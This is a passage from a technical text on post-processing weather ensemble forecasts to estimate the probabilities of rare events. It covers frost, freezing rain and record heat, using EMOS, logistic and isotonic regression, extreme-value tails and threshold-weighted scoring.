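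Pooling many stations gives steadier coefficients, which is how the Washington tests could work with 25 or 40 days. But it gives every station the same correction. Fraley and colleagues note that a model's bias is likely to differ by location and that newer methods allow for this. A station in a frost hollow would need a larger correction than the pooled one, so a pooled fit would forecast too little frost there.

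Upgrading the model can also make the fitted coefficients wrong. If an upgrade on the day before the example night removes the 0.6 °C warm bias, the old coefficients still subtract it and give a 9.1% probability of freezing, when the right answer is 4.2%. If the upgrade instead makes the model a further 1 °C too warm, the right answer is 25%. With a 40-day training window, it takes 40 days for all the training data to come from the new version. Vannitsem and colleagues list frequent model changes among the main challenges for post-processing. One remedy is to rerun the new version over past dates and train on those forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues considered this attractive but thought it often required too much computation. AI models should reduce the computation needed.

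Seasonal change causes a milder version of the same effect. A 40-day window in mid-April reaches back to early March, when nights were longer and the ground was colder. Trotta and colleagues saw biases drift as they forecast further ahead, even though they corrected each lead time separately. They suggest that the newest usable observation is older at longer lead times, so the correction lags behind the season and the current weather. Training data from the same weeks of earlier years would help, provided the model has not changed.

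EMOS fails most seriously for frost on nights that differ from the average night in the window. Suppose 30 of the 40 nights are cloudy and the model has no bias on them, while the other 10 are clear and the model is 2.4 °C too warm because it misses the cold air near the ground. The average bias is 0.6 °C, as in the example, and EMOS applies that correction every night. The changing bias also accounts for 1.08 of the fitted variance of 2.25. Separating the two kinds of night would reduce the standard deviation to about 1.1 °C and give a 43% chance of frost on a clear night and 0.8% on a cloudy night. EMOS gives 9.1% for both.

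The forecaster could not detect this from the ensemble's mean or variance. The solution is to give the regression more information, such as the forecast cloud cover and wind. *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* compares basic EMOS for wind gusts with a version that can also use other weather variables, location and time. This version is fitted by gradient boosting, which, according to Vannitsem and colleagues, updates the coefficient of the variable that helps most at each step, and so also selects which variables to use. Another option is to train only on past nights that resemble tonight, but this leaves fewer nights and brings back the problem of short training windows.

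## Estimating the event's probability directly from past events

EMOS estimates the whole distribution of tonight's minimum temperature, but the fruit grower only wants to know whether it will freeze. The forecaster can instead estimate the probability of frost directly, by recording whether each past night had frost and relating that outcome to the ensemble forecast for that night. This method needs no assumption about the shape of the temperature distribution, and it works for events that no single temperature defines, such as freezing rain. However, like the raw fraction, it ignores how close each night came to freezing, which loses a lot of information when the event is rare.

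### Logistic regression

A straight-line regression on yes-or-no outcomes would give some nights probabilities below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression avoids this by fitting the line to the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which can take any value. Wilks and Hamill (2007), in *Comparison of Ensemble-MOS Methods Using GFS Reforecasts*, used this version:

P(frost) = exp(L)/(1 + exp(L))

L = b₀ + b₁ × ensemble mean + b₂ × ensemble mean × spread,

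where the spread is the members' standard deviation. The last term lets the slope depend on the spread. When the members agree closely, the probability changes more steeply with the ensemble mean.

The values b₀ = 0.7, b₁ = −1.4 and b₂ = 0.25 are again invented. On the example night, with a mean of 2.6 °C and a spread of 1.0 °C, they give L = −2.29 and a 9.2% probability of frost, almost the same as from EMOS. The probability would be 16% with a spread of 2 °C and 6.8% with a spread of 0.5 °C. The spread has no effect when the ensemble mean is exactly zero. This is reasonable for a freezing threshold in degrees Celsius, because the chance of frost is then near one half whatever the spread. For any other threshold, the forecaster should measure temperatures from the threshold.

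Forecasters usually fit the coefficients by maximum likelihood, which means minimising the logarithmic score over the archive. With a 5% base rate, a 40-night window contains about two frosts, too few to determine three coefficients. If every frost in the archive came on a night with a colder ensemble mean than every frost-free night, the best-fitting slope is infinite and the formula gives only probabilities of 0 and 1. A penalty on large coefficients (regularisation) prevents this. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) used such a penalty to forecast rain from ECMWF's 50 perturbed members, and its inputs included pressure and temperature as well as rainfall. A frost forecaster could add cloud cover and wind in the same way.

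Wilks and Hamill compared logistic regression with EMOS on minimum temperatures at 19 US stations. They used 26 years of 15-member reforecasts, which are reruns of one fixed model version over past dates. For thresholds near the middle of the range, logistic regression was slightly better with 15 or 25 years of training data, and EMOS was usually better with less. For the coldest 5% of nights, the closest of their events to a rare frost, EMOS had the better Brier score in most cases, however long the training. The logistic forecasts made two days ahead for these cold nights in the cool season were not fully calibrated even after 15 years of training.

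The length of the training archive mattered more than the choice of method. Training on 15 or 25 years of forecasts instead of one or two improved the scores about as much as shortening the lead time by a day.

### Keeping the thresholds consistent

A grower may want to know the chance of −2 °C as well as 0 °C, because a harder frost does more damage. Fitting a separate regression for each threshold can give contradictory answers. Suppose that, at a typical spread, the fit for 0 °C is L = 0.7 − 1.15 × mean, and the fit for −2 °C, from far fewer events, is L = −2.5 − 0.5 × mean. The lines cross at an ensemble mean of 4.9 °C. On a night with a mean of 6 °C, the formulas give a 0.2% chance of 0 °C or below and a 0.4% chance of −2 °C or below. The second chance cannot be higher than the first, because every night that reaches −2 °C also reaches 0 °C.

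Extended logistic regression solves the problem by making the threshold q a predictor and fitting all thresholds together. For temperature,

P(T ≤ q) = exp(L)/(1 + exp(L)), with L = αq − β₀ − β₁ × ensemble mean.

The coefficient α is positive, so a higher threshold always has a higher probability. All thresholds share the slope β₁, so their lines are parallel and cannot cross. With α = β₁ = 1.15 and β₀ = −0.7, the chance of −2 °C on the 6 °C night is 0.02%, a tenth of the chance of 0 °C.

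The formula gives a probability for every threshold, so it is a full predictive distribution. Messner, Mayr and colleagues (2013), in *Extending extended logistic regression for ensemble post-processing*, rearrange it into a logistic distribution with centre (β₀ + β₁ × ensemble mean)/α and scale 1/α. For the example night, the centre is 2.0 °C and the standard deviation is 1.6 °C, while EMOS gives 2.0 °C and 1.5 °C. Extended logistic regression is therefore close to EMOS with a different bell curve, but its coefficients are estimated from a few chosen thresholds instead of the temperatures themselves. *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics* (2013) found the two methods about equally good for rainfall.

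Forecasters who do not trust the logistic shape can use ordered logistic regression. It uses the same slope for every threshold but gives each threshold its own intercept, and it requires the intercepts to be in order. It gives probabilities only for the thresholds used in the fit.

Messner and colleagues tested these versions on ECMWF ensemble forecasts of wind speed and daily rainfall at one station in Paris and one in Vienna, using nine thresholds. Separate regressions needed 27 coefficients, ordered regression 11 and extended regression 4. The ordered version did as well as the extended one or slightly better, and the separate regressions mostly did worse. With only 50 days of training, the separate regressions for wind in Vienna scored worse than the raw ensemble.

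Extended regression also did badly for very heavy rain in Vienna until the fit included a threshold at the 95th percentile. Someone interested in a 1% event should therefore not rely on a fit whose most extreme threshold is a 10% event.

### Correcting issued probabilities with isotonic regression

A forecaster who already issues frost probabilities, from EMOS or any other method, can correct them with past outcomes. Isotonic regression finds the function f that minimises

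Σ (f(pᵢ) − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the probability issued on night i and oᵢ is 1 if frost followed and 0 if it did not. The only condition is that f never decreases, so a night with a higher issued probability never ends up below one with a lower probability. The sum is proportional to the Brier score, so no other order-preserving correction has a better Brier score on the same archive.

The algorithm, called pool adjacent violators, sorts the nights by issued probability. Wherever the observed frequency falls as the issued probability rises, it merges the neighbouring groups and gives them their combined frequency. It repeats this until the frequencies no longer fall. The table shows the result for 600 invented nights, 30 of them with frost, sorted into five groups to keep the arithmetic short.

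| Issued probability | Nights | Frosts | Observed frequency | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1% | 300 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1–3% | 120 | 3 | 2.5% | 2% |
| 3–6% | 80 | 1 | 1.3% | 2% |
| 6–12% | 60 | 6 | 10% | 10% |
| above 12% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 50% |

The second and third groups are out of order, so the algorithm merges them into 200 nights with 4 frosts. The 9.1% from EMOS becomes 10%.

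The first row has the same problem as the raw fraction. No frost occurred on the 300 nights with the lowest probabilities, so isotonic regression corrects all of them to exactly zero. If the true chance on those nights averaged 0.4%, a run of 300 without frost would still happen 30% of the time. The algorithm normally starts from single nights, so the lowest group gets zero whenever the night with the lowest issued probability had no frost, which is nearly always the case for a rare event. Software often gives a new forecast below the archive's range the value of the lowest group, as in *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026), so that night gets zero too. A single frost on a night given zero makes the logarithmic score infinite.

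A simple fix is to apply one of the adjusted counts to the lowest group. The Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/301, or 0.17%. Another option is to keep the original probabilities in any group without events, which preserves the difference between a night forecast at 0.01% and one forecast at 0.9%.

*Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that isotonic regression is perfectly calibrated on the archive used to fit it, so the forecaster has to check its calibration on other nights. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proves that its calibration error on new cases also shrinks to zero as the archive grows, but this gives little assurance when the archive holds 30 frosts. Isotonic regression also can't separate nights that received the same probability. If EMOS gives 9.1% to both clear and cloudy nights, isotonic regression gives them all the same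 value.

### What a yes or no discards

Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, worked out how much the direct approach loses. In their model, the observed quantity is the sum of a predictable part and noise:

Y = μ + ν.

The predictable part μ depends on information available when the forecaster issues the forecast, such as the ensemble mean, and varies from case to case with variance s². The noise ν has a known, constant variance σ². Both are normally distributed. Because σ² is constant, the predictors shift the distribution without changing its width, and the chance of exceeding a threshold Q is Φ((μ − Q)/σ).

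The direct method learns this chance from yes-or-no outcomes by minimising the logarithmic score. The distribution method learns μ from the observed values and then calculates the chance from the formula. Baggio and Muzy define the error of each as the mean squared difference between its probabilities and the true ones. For an event with base rate p, they find that as p becomes small,

error of the distribution method / error of the direct method ≈ K × p ln(1/p).

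K depends on the model and on the ratio of noise to signal, but not on p. The formula therefore shows how the advantage changes with p, but not how large it is at a particular p. The formula's ratio falls by a factor of five between a 10% event and a 1% event.

The source of this result is easier to see with no predictors, when the forecaster estimates one constant chance of frost, p, from N nights. Counting frosts gives an estimate with variance p(1 − p)/N. If the forecaster knows the standard deviation and estimates only the mean temperature, the variance is φ(z)²/N, where z is the threshold's distance from the mean in standard deviations. For a rare event, φ(z) is roughly p|z| and z² is roughly 2 ln(1/p), so the ratio of the second variance to the first is roughly 2p ln(1/p). As with ensemble members, the fit has a smaller variance because it uses every recorded temperature, while few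 nights add to the count.

The table gives the number of yes-or-no nights that carry as much information as one night's temperature in this simple case.

| Chance of the event | p ln(1/p) | Nights needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 0.046 | 14 |
| 0.1% | 0.0069 | 88 |

These figures assume the forecaster knows the spread. A real forecaster has to estimate it, which cuts the advantage at 1% to a factor of about 4, as in the earlier comparison between counting members and fitting a distribution to them.

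Baggio and Muzy checked their formulas by simulation. They generated data from the model with 12 random inputs and trained two small neural networks of the same design, one on the yes-or-no outcomes and one on the values. They trained each network on 65,536 cases and repeated the training on 30 independent datasets, for events with base rates from 30% down to 0.1%. The errors followed the predicted curves. But they had fitted one constant per curve, so the simulation confirms only how the errors change with p, not their size.

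They also measured the Peirce skill score, which is the share of events that get a yes-or-no warning minus the share of non-events that get one. For the distribution method, the score kept rising as events became rarer, because in this model the rarest events happen mostly when the predictable part is unusually large. For the direct method, it rose and then fell as the training data came to contain too few events.

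### Wind and rain in south-eastern France

The same paper repeats the comparison on real weather, where the assumptions do not hold exactly. It uses data from 2016 to 2018, with 278 stations for wind speed and 268 for hourly rainfall, and forecasts one to six hours ahead. The inputs were recent readings from each station and its ten nearest neighbours, plus single forecasts from two models of the French weather service. The study did not use ensembles, but its question about training applies equally to them.

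Both methods used the same type of neural network and about 3.5 million training cases. The direct method needed a separate network for each threshold, while the distribution method needed one for wind and one for rain. The wind network produced a distribution designed for turbulent flow, and the rain network produced a probability of no rain plus a lognormal distribution for the amount.

The table gives the logarithmic score, for which lower is better, and the AUC. The AUC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event received a higher probability than a randomly chosen case without it.

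| Event and its base rate | Hours ahead | Log score, direct | Log score, distribution | AUC, direct | AUC, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, 5% | 1 | 0.095 | 0.085 | 0.958 | 0.965 |
| Wind, 5% | 6 | 0.129 | 0.111 | 0.934 | 0.943 |
| Wind, 0.5% | 1 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.963 | 0.982 |
| Wind, 0.5% | 6 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.955 | 0.969 |
| Rain, about 4% | 1 | 0.075 | 0.069 | 0.971 | 0.975 |
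| Rain, about 4% | 6 | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.934 | 0.942 |
| Rain, about 0.4% | 1 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.954 | 0.972 |
| Rain, about 0.4% | 6 | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.872 | 0.941 |

The distribution method was better than the direct method in every row. Its logarithmic score was 8 to 14% lower for the more common events and 28 to 47% lower for the rarer ones. For the rarest rain events six hours ahead, the direct method had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of the base rate, while the distribution method had a better one.

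For wind, the Peirce skill score of the distribution method rose as events became rarer, as in the simulation. For rain, it stayed at about 0.85 one hour ahead and 0.75 six hours ahead, and the gap between the two methods widened only because the direct method's score fell. Baggio and Muzy suggest that the predictors distinguish wet hours from dry ones better than heavy rain from extreme rain.

The scores cover both the test data and the data the researchers used to decide when to stop training, which probably makes both methods look better than they are. The ranking was the same on the test data alone. The researchers also did not search extensively for the best network settings, so a more carefully tuned direct method might have narrowed the gap.

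### When the direct method can win

The p ln(1/p) result assumes that the chosen family of distributions is right and that the archive contains many events. If the family is wrong, some error remains no matter how much data is added. In the earlier gamma example, once there are more than about 75 cases, counting the values above 6 is more accurate than fitting a normal distribution.

Baggio and Muzy accept that an unsuitable distribution family could remove the advantage. For rain, the choice among the suitable families they tried made little difference, although the Weibull did slightly worse. This is reassuring for events with probabilities down to about 0.2%, the rarest rain event they tested.

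Messner and colleagues found a milder form of this effect. Extended logistic regression, which is fitted to thresholds, and a version fitted to the actual wind and rain values describe the same distribution, but the first gave better probabilities for those thresholds and the second gave a better CRPS. *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts* (2024) likewise suggests that models built for one threshold should do better there, because they are trained to predict that event. Together with the results of Wilks and Hamill, this suggests using the direct method for fairly common events with a long archive, and a distribution for rare ones.

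The example station has 600 April nights, 30 of them with frost, which is enough to try both methods. A forecaster can also combine them by fitting EMOS and then checking its probabilities against the record of frosts, as long as the check does not introduce new probabilities of zero.

### Freezing rain

Some events can't be defined by a single quantity crossing a threshold. Freezing rain usually starts as snow, melts in a layer of warm air and falls into a shallow layer of freezing air near the ground, where it freezes on contact with roads and branches. If the cold layer is deeper, the drops refreeze and land as ice pellets. Without a warm layer, the snow never melts. The air at thermometer height may be −1 °C in all three cases, so a distribution for that temperature is not enough to distinguish them.

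The type of precipitation depends on the temperature at many heights. Becker, Gagne and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Precipitation Type Diagnosis and Uncertainty Quantification*, cite evidence that changes of less than 0.5 °C near the ground can alter the type, while estimates of the current temperature there can be wrong by 4 °C or more.

Scheuerer, Gregory and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic Precipitation-Type Forecasting Based on GEFS Ensemble Forecasts of Vertical Temperature Profiles*, estimated the probabilities from past reports of each type. They used the wet-bulb temperature, the temperature to which air cools when water evaporates into it until it is saturated. For every past report of rain, snow, ice pellets, freezing rain or freezing drizzle, they took the forecast profile at 16 heights from the ground to 1,500 m. They then described how the profiles for each type were distributed.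 If uₖ(x) is the density of profile x among past cases of type k, and πₖ is that type's base rate, Bayes' theorem gives

P(type k | x) = πₖuₖ(x) / Σ πᵢuᵢ(x), summed over all types i.

The base rates are specific to the station, month and time of day. For example, suppose 60% of a station's January precipitation reports are snow, 37% rain and 3% freezing rain. Suppose also that tonight's profile is 20 times as common with freezing rain as with snow, and twice as common with rain as with snow. Multiplying the base rates for snow, rain and freezing rain by 1, 2 and 20 gives 0.6, 0.74 and 0.6. If precipitation falls, the probability of freezing rain is therefore 0.6/(0.6 + 0.74 + 0.6), or 31%. With a 40% chance of precipitation, the overall chance of freezing rain is about 12%.

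Sixteen correlated temperatures are too many to use directly. Scheuerer and colleagues broke each profile into patterns, such as the whole profile being warmer than usual, and found that only about the first two carried useful information. They reduced the influence of the others by artificially increasing their variance. Without this step, the Brier score for the freezing types was about twice that of a constant base-rate forecast. They calculated the probabilities from each ensemble member's profile and averaged them.

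They tested the method at 551 stations, nearly all in the United States, on 12 cool seasons starting in 2001, training each time on the previous five seasons. The probabilities were well calibrated for all five precipitation types. For rain and snow, the method was about as good as the one the US National Weather Service was using, and it was clearly better for the freezing types combined. Its skill for ice pellets and freezing drizzle was low, partly because many automatic stations could not report them. The forecasts gave a strong signal of freezing rain six days before a major ice storm in January 2009, but the signal was still weak two days before a more complicated storm in February 2013.

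Training on one season instead of five hardly affected the forecasts of rain and snow but made those of the freezing types much worse, because one season has too few freezing events. A shortage of events hampers every direct method. Scheuerer and colleagues eased it by pooling data from all stations, assuming that the same profile gives the same precipitation everywhere.

Becker and colleagues instead trained a neural network on public reports from a phone app, about 2% of which were of freezing rain. Many reports were wrong, and a network trained on all of them gave substantial probabilities of frozen precipitation even when the surface was well above freezing. The researchers therefore removed freezing-rain reports if the wet-bulb temperature at the surface was above 0 °C or if the profile crossed 0 °C fewer than twice. This and similar rules for the other types cut the data from 2.55 million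 cases to 1.5 million. They applied the same rules to the test cases, so the test scores don't measure how well the network handles genuine freezing rain when the weather model's profile is wrong.

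## Thresholds far out in the tail

The freezing point is only 1.3 standard deviations below the mean of the example night's corrected distribution, so the choice between a normal and a logistic distribution hardly affected the chance of frost. A grower whose trees survive a light frost but die at −6 °C needs the probability of a temperature much further from the mean, and there the choice greatly changes the result. Both distributions in the table have a mean of 2.0 °C and a standard deviation of 1.5 °C.

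| Threshold | Normal | Logistic | Logistic divided by normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 9.1% | 8.2% | 0.9 |
| −2 °C | 0.38% | 0.79% | 2 |
| −4 °C | 0.003% | 0.07% | 22 |
| −6 °C | 0.000005% | 0.006% | 1,300 |

At −6 °C, the normal distribution gives about 5 chances in 100 million and the logistic about 6 in 100,000. The station's record of 600 nights is too short to show which is closer, because even if the logistic figure were right for every night, there would be a 96% chance that none reached −6 °C. The normal figure is also very sensitive to the standard deviation. Reducing the standard deviation from 1.5 °C to 1.2 °C roughly halves the chance of frost but divides the chance of −6 °C by about 3,700.

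To check probabilities this small, researchers have to pool thousands of places. The best evidence so far concerns record heat on a global grid.

### How EMOS changes the odds of record heat

Wang, Zhang and Hou (2026), in *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records*, tested whether a correction that improves temperature forecasts overall also improves the probability of a record. They used archived forecasts started once a day from 15 March to 31 December 2022, on a 1.5-degree grid (up to 167 km between points), and checked them against ERA5 at 6,693 land grid cells. The forecasts came from ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble, Google's 64-member WeatherNext 2 (the predecessor of WeatherNext 3), and Pangu-Weather, an AI model that gives a single forecast.

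The event was a daily maximum above the highest value in ERA5 for that cell and calendar month in 1979–2017. The threshold stayed fixed, so one cell could exceed it on several days. Over the first seven forecast days, the event occurred in 42,007 of 13.7 million cases, or 0.3%. Each case is one cell, one starting date and one forecast day, so the same hot day at a cell usually counts seven times, and the sample contains only about 6,000 distinct pairs of cell and hot day.

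For the two ensembles, Wang and colleagues fitted a normal EMOS distribution to the previous 60 days of forecasts, pooling each cell with its land neighbours. The table shows the effect over days 1 to 7. An occurrence ratio of 1 means that the total forecast probability of records was correct.

| Forecast | CRPS | Occurrence ratio for records | Brier score for records (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
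| WeatherNext 2, raw | 0.964 K | 0.37 | 25.0 |
| WeatherNext 2 with EMOS | 0.687 K | 1.97 | 23.8 |
| ECMWF ensemble, raw | 1.023 K | 1.09 | 28.2 |
| ECMWF ensemble with EMOS | 0.815 K | 2.81 | 30.0 |

EMOS improved the CRPS of WeatherNext 2 by 29%, but it changed the average forecast probability of records from about a third of their observed frequency to twice that frequency. For the ECMWF ensemble, the average probability went from nearly right to almost three times too high, and the Brier score for records got worse. The CRPS can improve despite such errors because they involve so little probability. Records occurred in 0.3% of cases, so an occurrence ratio of 2 means an average forecast probability of about 0.6%. Moving 0.3 percentage points into the tail worsens the CRPS only slightly, and a better fit everywhere else can outweigh that.

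The excess was larger for higher thresholds. The next table adds the 99th percentile for the month and two thresholds above the record, measured in standard deviations of daily temperatures around their seasonal normal.

| Threshold | Cases | WeatherNext 2 with EMOS | ECMWF ensemble with EMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 307,394 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Record | 42,007 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Record + 0.5 standard deviations | 6,106 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
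| Record + 1 standard deviation | 654 | 6.7 | 12.5 |

The last row is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 7 to 30 for the ECMWF ensemble, but even 7 would be a large error. The true excess may be larger than estimated, because Wang and colleagues represented each EMOS distribution by 50 evenly spaced quantiles, so any probability below 1% became zero.

Individual low probabilities were also misleading. When WeatherNext 2 with EMOS forecast a 6–10% chance of a record, records occurred 2.4% of the time.

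The study doesn't separate the effects of the corrected mean, the fitted width and the normal shape. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found a milder version of the same problem. They suspect the normal shape is the cause, because real temperatures seem to have a shorter upper tail than the normal distribution. In their data, EMOS raised the ECMWF ensemble's occurrence ratio for records from 0.68 to 1.39 (they publish the inverse). If they are right, a logistic distribution would have made the heat forecasts worse, because its tails are heavier.

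EMOS nevertheless improved the Brier score for records by 14% three days ahead in that study, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it worsened the score for the same ensemble. Wessel and colleagues trained on two years of forecasts instead of 60 days, which may explain part of the difference, but they also used a finer grid and a different dataset as the truth. EMOS therefore doesn't always make record forecasts worse, but a better CRPS doesn't guarantee that it has improved them.

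### Repairing the record probability

Wang and colleagues tried two corrections. The simpler one applied isotonic regression to the probabilities from WeatherNext 2 with EMOS, fitted to how often records occurred in the previous 60 days of forecasts over all land cells. This lowered the occurrence ratio from 1.97 to 0.97 and the Brier score from 23.8 to 21.0. Each fit corrects only one threshold, so a user who also wants the probability of exceeding the record by 2 °C needs another fit, based on far fewer events.

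The other repair was a neural network called STAC, short for spatially conditioned tail-aware calibration. It generates 50 ensemble members from Pangu-Weather's current and recent forecasts and from land-surface and climate information. It was trained to minimise the CRPS plus a second CRPS that emphasises the upper tail. Over days 1 to 7, its occurrence ratio ranged from 0.91 to 1.07 across the four thresholds and was 1.07 at the record. Its Brier score of 21.2 was indistinguishable from that of the isotonic repair.

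STAC beat WeatherNext 2 with EMOS by giving less probability to records that did not happen. Splitting the Brier score shows this:

| Part of the Brier score (× 10⁻⁴) | WeatherNext 2 with EMOS | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a record | 12.2 | 16.1 |
| Cases without a record | 11.5 | 5.1 |

On record-breaking days, STAC underestimated the event's probability more often than the competing forecast did. Someone more concerned about missing an event than about a false alarm could reasonably prefer the competing forecast despite its worse total.

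At days 8 to 10, STAC forecast about the right number of records, with an occurrence ratio of 1.09 against 2.73 for WeatherNext 2 with EMOS. But it was worse at ranking days by risk, with an AUC of 0.889 against 0.965, and both raw ensembles also ranked days better than STAC. Isotonic regression can correct a wrong total but cannot reorder the cases, so at longer lead times, correcting a forecast that ranks well looks more promising than using one with the right frequency but weaker ranking. Wang and colleagues did not apply isotonic regression at days 8 to 10.

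Forecasts can also get the global total right but be wrong locally. In the 20% of cells where the record lies closest to the 99th percentile, STAC's week-ahead forecasts had 1.7 times as many records as occurred, and those of WeatherNext 2 with EMOS had 2.3 times as many.

The main results cover one year and one coarse grid, with a daily maximum taken from four values a day. A check on 2020 gave a similar ratio for STAC (1.03) and a larger excess for the ECMWF ensemble with EMOS (4.89), though some of the preparation for this check used data from the test year. Neither the code nor the trained network is public, so other researchers cannot yet reproduce STAC. The forecasts and ERA5 are public, so anyone can repeat the EMOS and isotonic results.

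### Extreme-value distributions

A normal or logistic curve takes its tail from a formula that forecasters chose for the middle of the distribution. Extreme-value theory instead describes the tail itself. For most familiar distributions, the amounts by which values pass a far-out threshold follow the generalised Pareto distribution more and more closely as the threshold moves outwards. For cold, with a starting threshold u and a temperature y degrees below it,

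P(T ≤ u − y) = P(T ≤ u) × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ is a scale parameter in degrees, not the standard deviation, and ξ is the shape parameter. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail. At ξ = 0 the last factor becomes exp(−y/σ). With a negative ξ the tail ends at y = σ/|ξ|, and anything colder has zero probability. The related generalised extreme value distribution describes the most extreme value in a long block of data, such as the coldest night of a winter, and has the same shape parameter.

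Suppose tonight's chance of −1.5 °C or below is 1% and σ is 0.6 °C. The table shows the probabilities the formula gives for colder thresholds with four tail shapes.

| Shape ξ | −3 °C | −6 °C |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.03% | impossible |
| −0.1 | 0.06% | 1 in 100 million |
| 0 | 0.08% | 6 in a million |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 4 in 100,000 |

At −3 °C, the tail shape, ξ, changes the probability by a factor of three or four. At −6 °C, it determines whether the event is impossible or could occur during the lifetime of a long-running service. The formula comes from theory, but the forecaster has to estimate ξ from the few observations beyond the starting threshold. If 1% of nights pass that threshold, a 600-night record contains only six such observations, so pooling data from similar stations is almost unavoidable.

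Extreme-value tails are most useful for methods that cannot forecast values beyond those already observed. Quantile regression forests build a forecast by averaging past observations from similar situations, so they can never forecast more rain than the wettest case in the archive. *Distributional Regression U-Nets for the Postprocessing of Precipitation Ensemble Forecasts* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) describes how the French weather service, Météo-France, avoids this by fitting an extended generalised Pareto distribution to the forest's rainfall output. The extended distribution covers the whole range of rainfall, so forecasters don't need to choose a threshold where the tail begins.

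In their own test, on three-hour rainfall in southern France, Pic and colleagues gave the forests simpler tails from a gamma or normal distribution. A neural network that directly predicted the parameters of such distributions forecast heavy rain better than the forests, with or without the added tails. But it was not calibrated in the wettest areas, where heavy rain matters most.

### Allowing for uncertain parameters

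The EMOS probabilities so far assume that the fitted coefficients are exact. This matters little for thresholds near the mean, but far out in the tail a small error in the distribution's width can change the probability a lot. Averaging over plausible values of the coefficients gives heavier tails, because the wider distributions add more probability there than the narrower ones remove.

Siegert, Sansom and Williams (2015), in *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration*, give the exact result for a regression with a constant variance, which is EMOS without the ensemble-variance term. After training on n nights, the predictive distribution is a Student's t with n − 2 degrees of freedom, and its squared scale is

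c² [1 + 1/n + (m − m̄)²/Σ(mₜ − m̄)²],

where c² is the estimated error variance, m is tonight's ensemble mean, mₜ is the ensemble mean on training night t and m̄ is their average. The last term widens the forecast when tonight is unlike the training nights.

With n = 40, c = 1.5 °C and an ordinary ensemble mean, the chance of frost on the example night rises only from 9.1% to 9.8%, but the chance of −6 °C rises about 60-fold, from 5 in 100 million to 3 in a million. The chance of −6 °C would be 6 in a million if that night's ensemble mean were two standard deviations colder than the average of the training nights and the corrected mean were still 2.0 °C.

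Full EMOS has no such formula, so Siegert and colleagues bootstrap the archive of past nights, refit the coefficients to each resampled archive, and average the resulting normal distributions. On 8,879 two-day temperature forecasts for a grid point near New York, this improved the logarithmic score and the CRPS for short and long training windows. For the logarithmic score, the best window was 50 days with the correction and 400 days without it. Forecasters can therefore keep a short window, which follows the season, with less error in the tails. The corrected distributions were slightly too wide.

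*Calibrated EMOS* (Gaetan, Giummolè and Mameli, 2024) corrects the forecast probabilities directly. Suppose EMOS gives a 1% chance of −1.5 °C or below. The method treats the fitted distribution as the truth, generates a few hundred artificial archives from it and refits EMOS to each. Each refit has a temperature that it gives a 1% chance of falling below, and the method calculates the probability of falling below that temperature under the original distribution. If these probabilities average 2%, the forecaster issues 2% instead of 1%.

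The test used daily wind speeds at German stations, forecasts from ECMWF's 50-member ensemble, and training windows of only 25 days. The table shows how often the wind exceeded a limit it should have exceeded 1% of the time.

| Station and distribution | Ordinary EMOS | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Central Germany, log-normal | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Central Germany, generalised extreme value | 4.1% | 2.1% |
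| Northern Germany, truncated logistic | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Northern Germany, truncated normal | 3.8% | 1.6% |

Ordinary EMOS gave too little probability to strong winds in all four cases, and the correction removed most of the error. The extreme-value distribution did worst, probably because 25 days are too few to estimate its extra shape parameter. *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty with application to ocean storm* (2015) reports a similar weakness in simulations with generalised Pareto tails and 50 years of data, where forecasts that treated the best parameter estimates as exact underpredicted large values. Averaging over the uncertain parameters did much better. *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (2025) and *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) build on this kind of averaging to forecast peaks larger than any in the data.

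The correction assumes that the family of distributions is right. At the station in central Germany, truncated normal and logistic distributions fitted poorly, and Gaetan and colleagues report unsatisfactory results for them. The correction also makes tails heavier, so it would probably have worsened the excess of forecast heat records. It suits cases where the archive is short and the distribution's shape has passed a check on pooled data. It is also slow, taking about 34 minutes per station on a 37-core computer for the whole German record.

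### Training on the tail

A forecaster can also change the score that the fit minimises. An obvious idea is to give extreme cases more weight in training, but this biases the probabilities. Suppose the true chance of frost is 9.1% and the training counts every frost night double. The probability that minimises the weighted Brier score is then

2 × 0.091/(2 × 0.091 + 0.909) = 16.7%.

*Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (Wessel, Ferro and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the problem in wind forecasts for 124 UK stations. Training EMOS with extra weight on strong winds improved the CRPS by 26% on days with very strong winds. But over all days, the Brier score for such winds was 18% worse, because the model forecast them far too often.

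Their solution puts the weight on thresholds, not on outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS adds up the Brier score only over the thresholds that matter. For temperatures at or below a limit τ it is

twCRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx, integrated over x from −∞ to τ.

Every night counts, including those without frost, so a forecaster cannot gain by exaggerating. For strong winds the integral runs from τ upwards.

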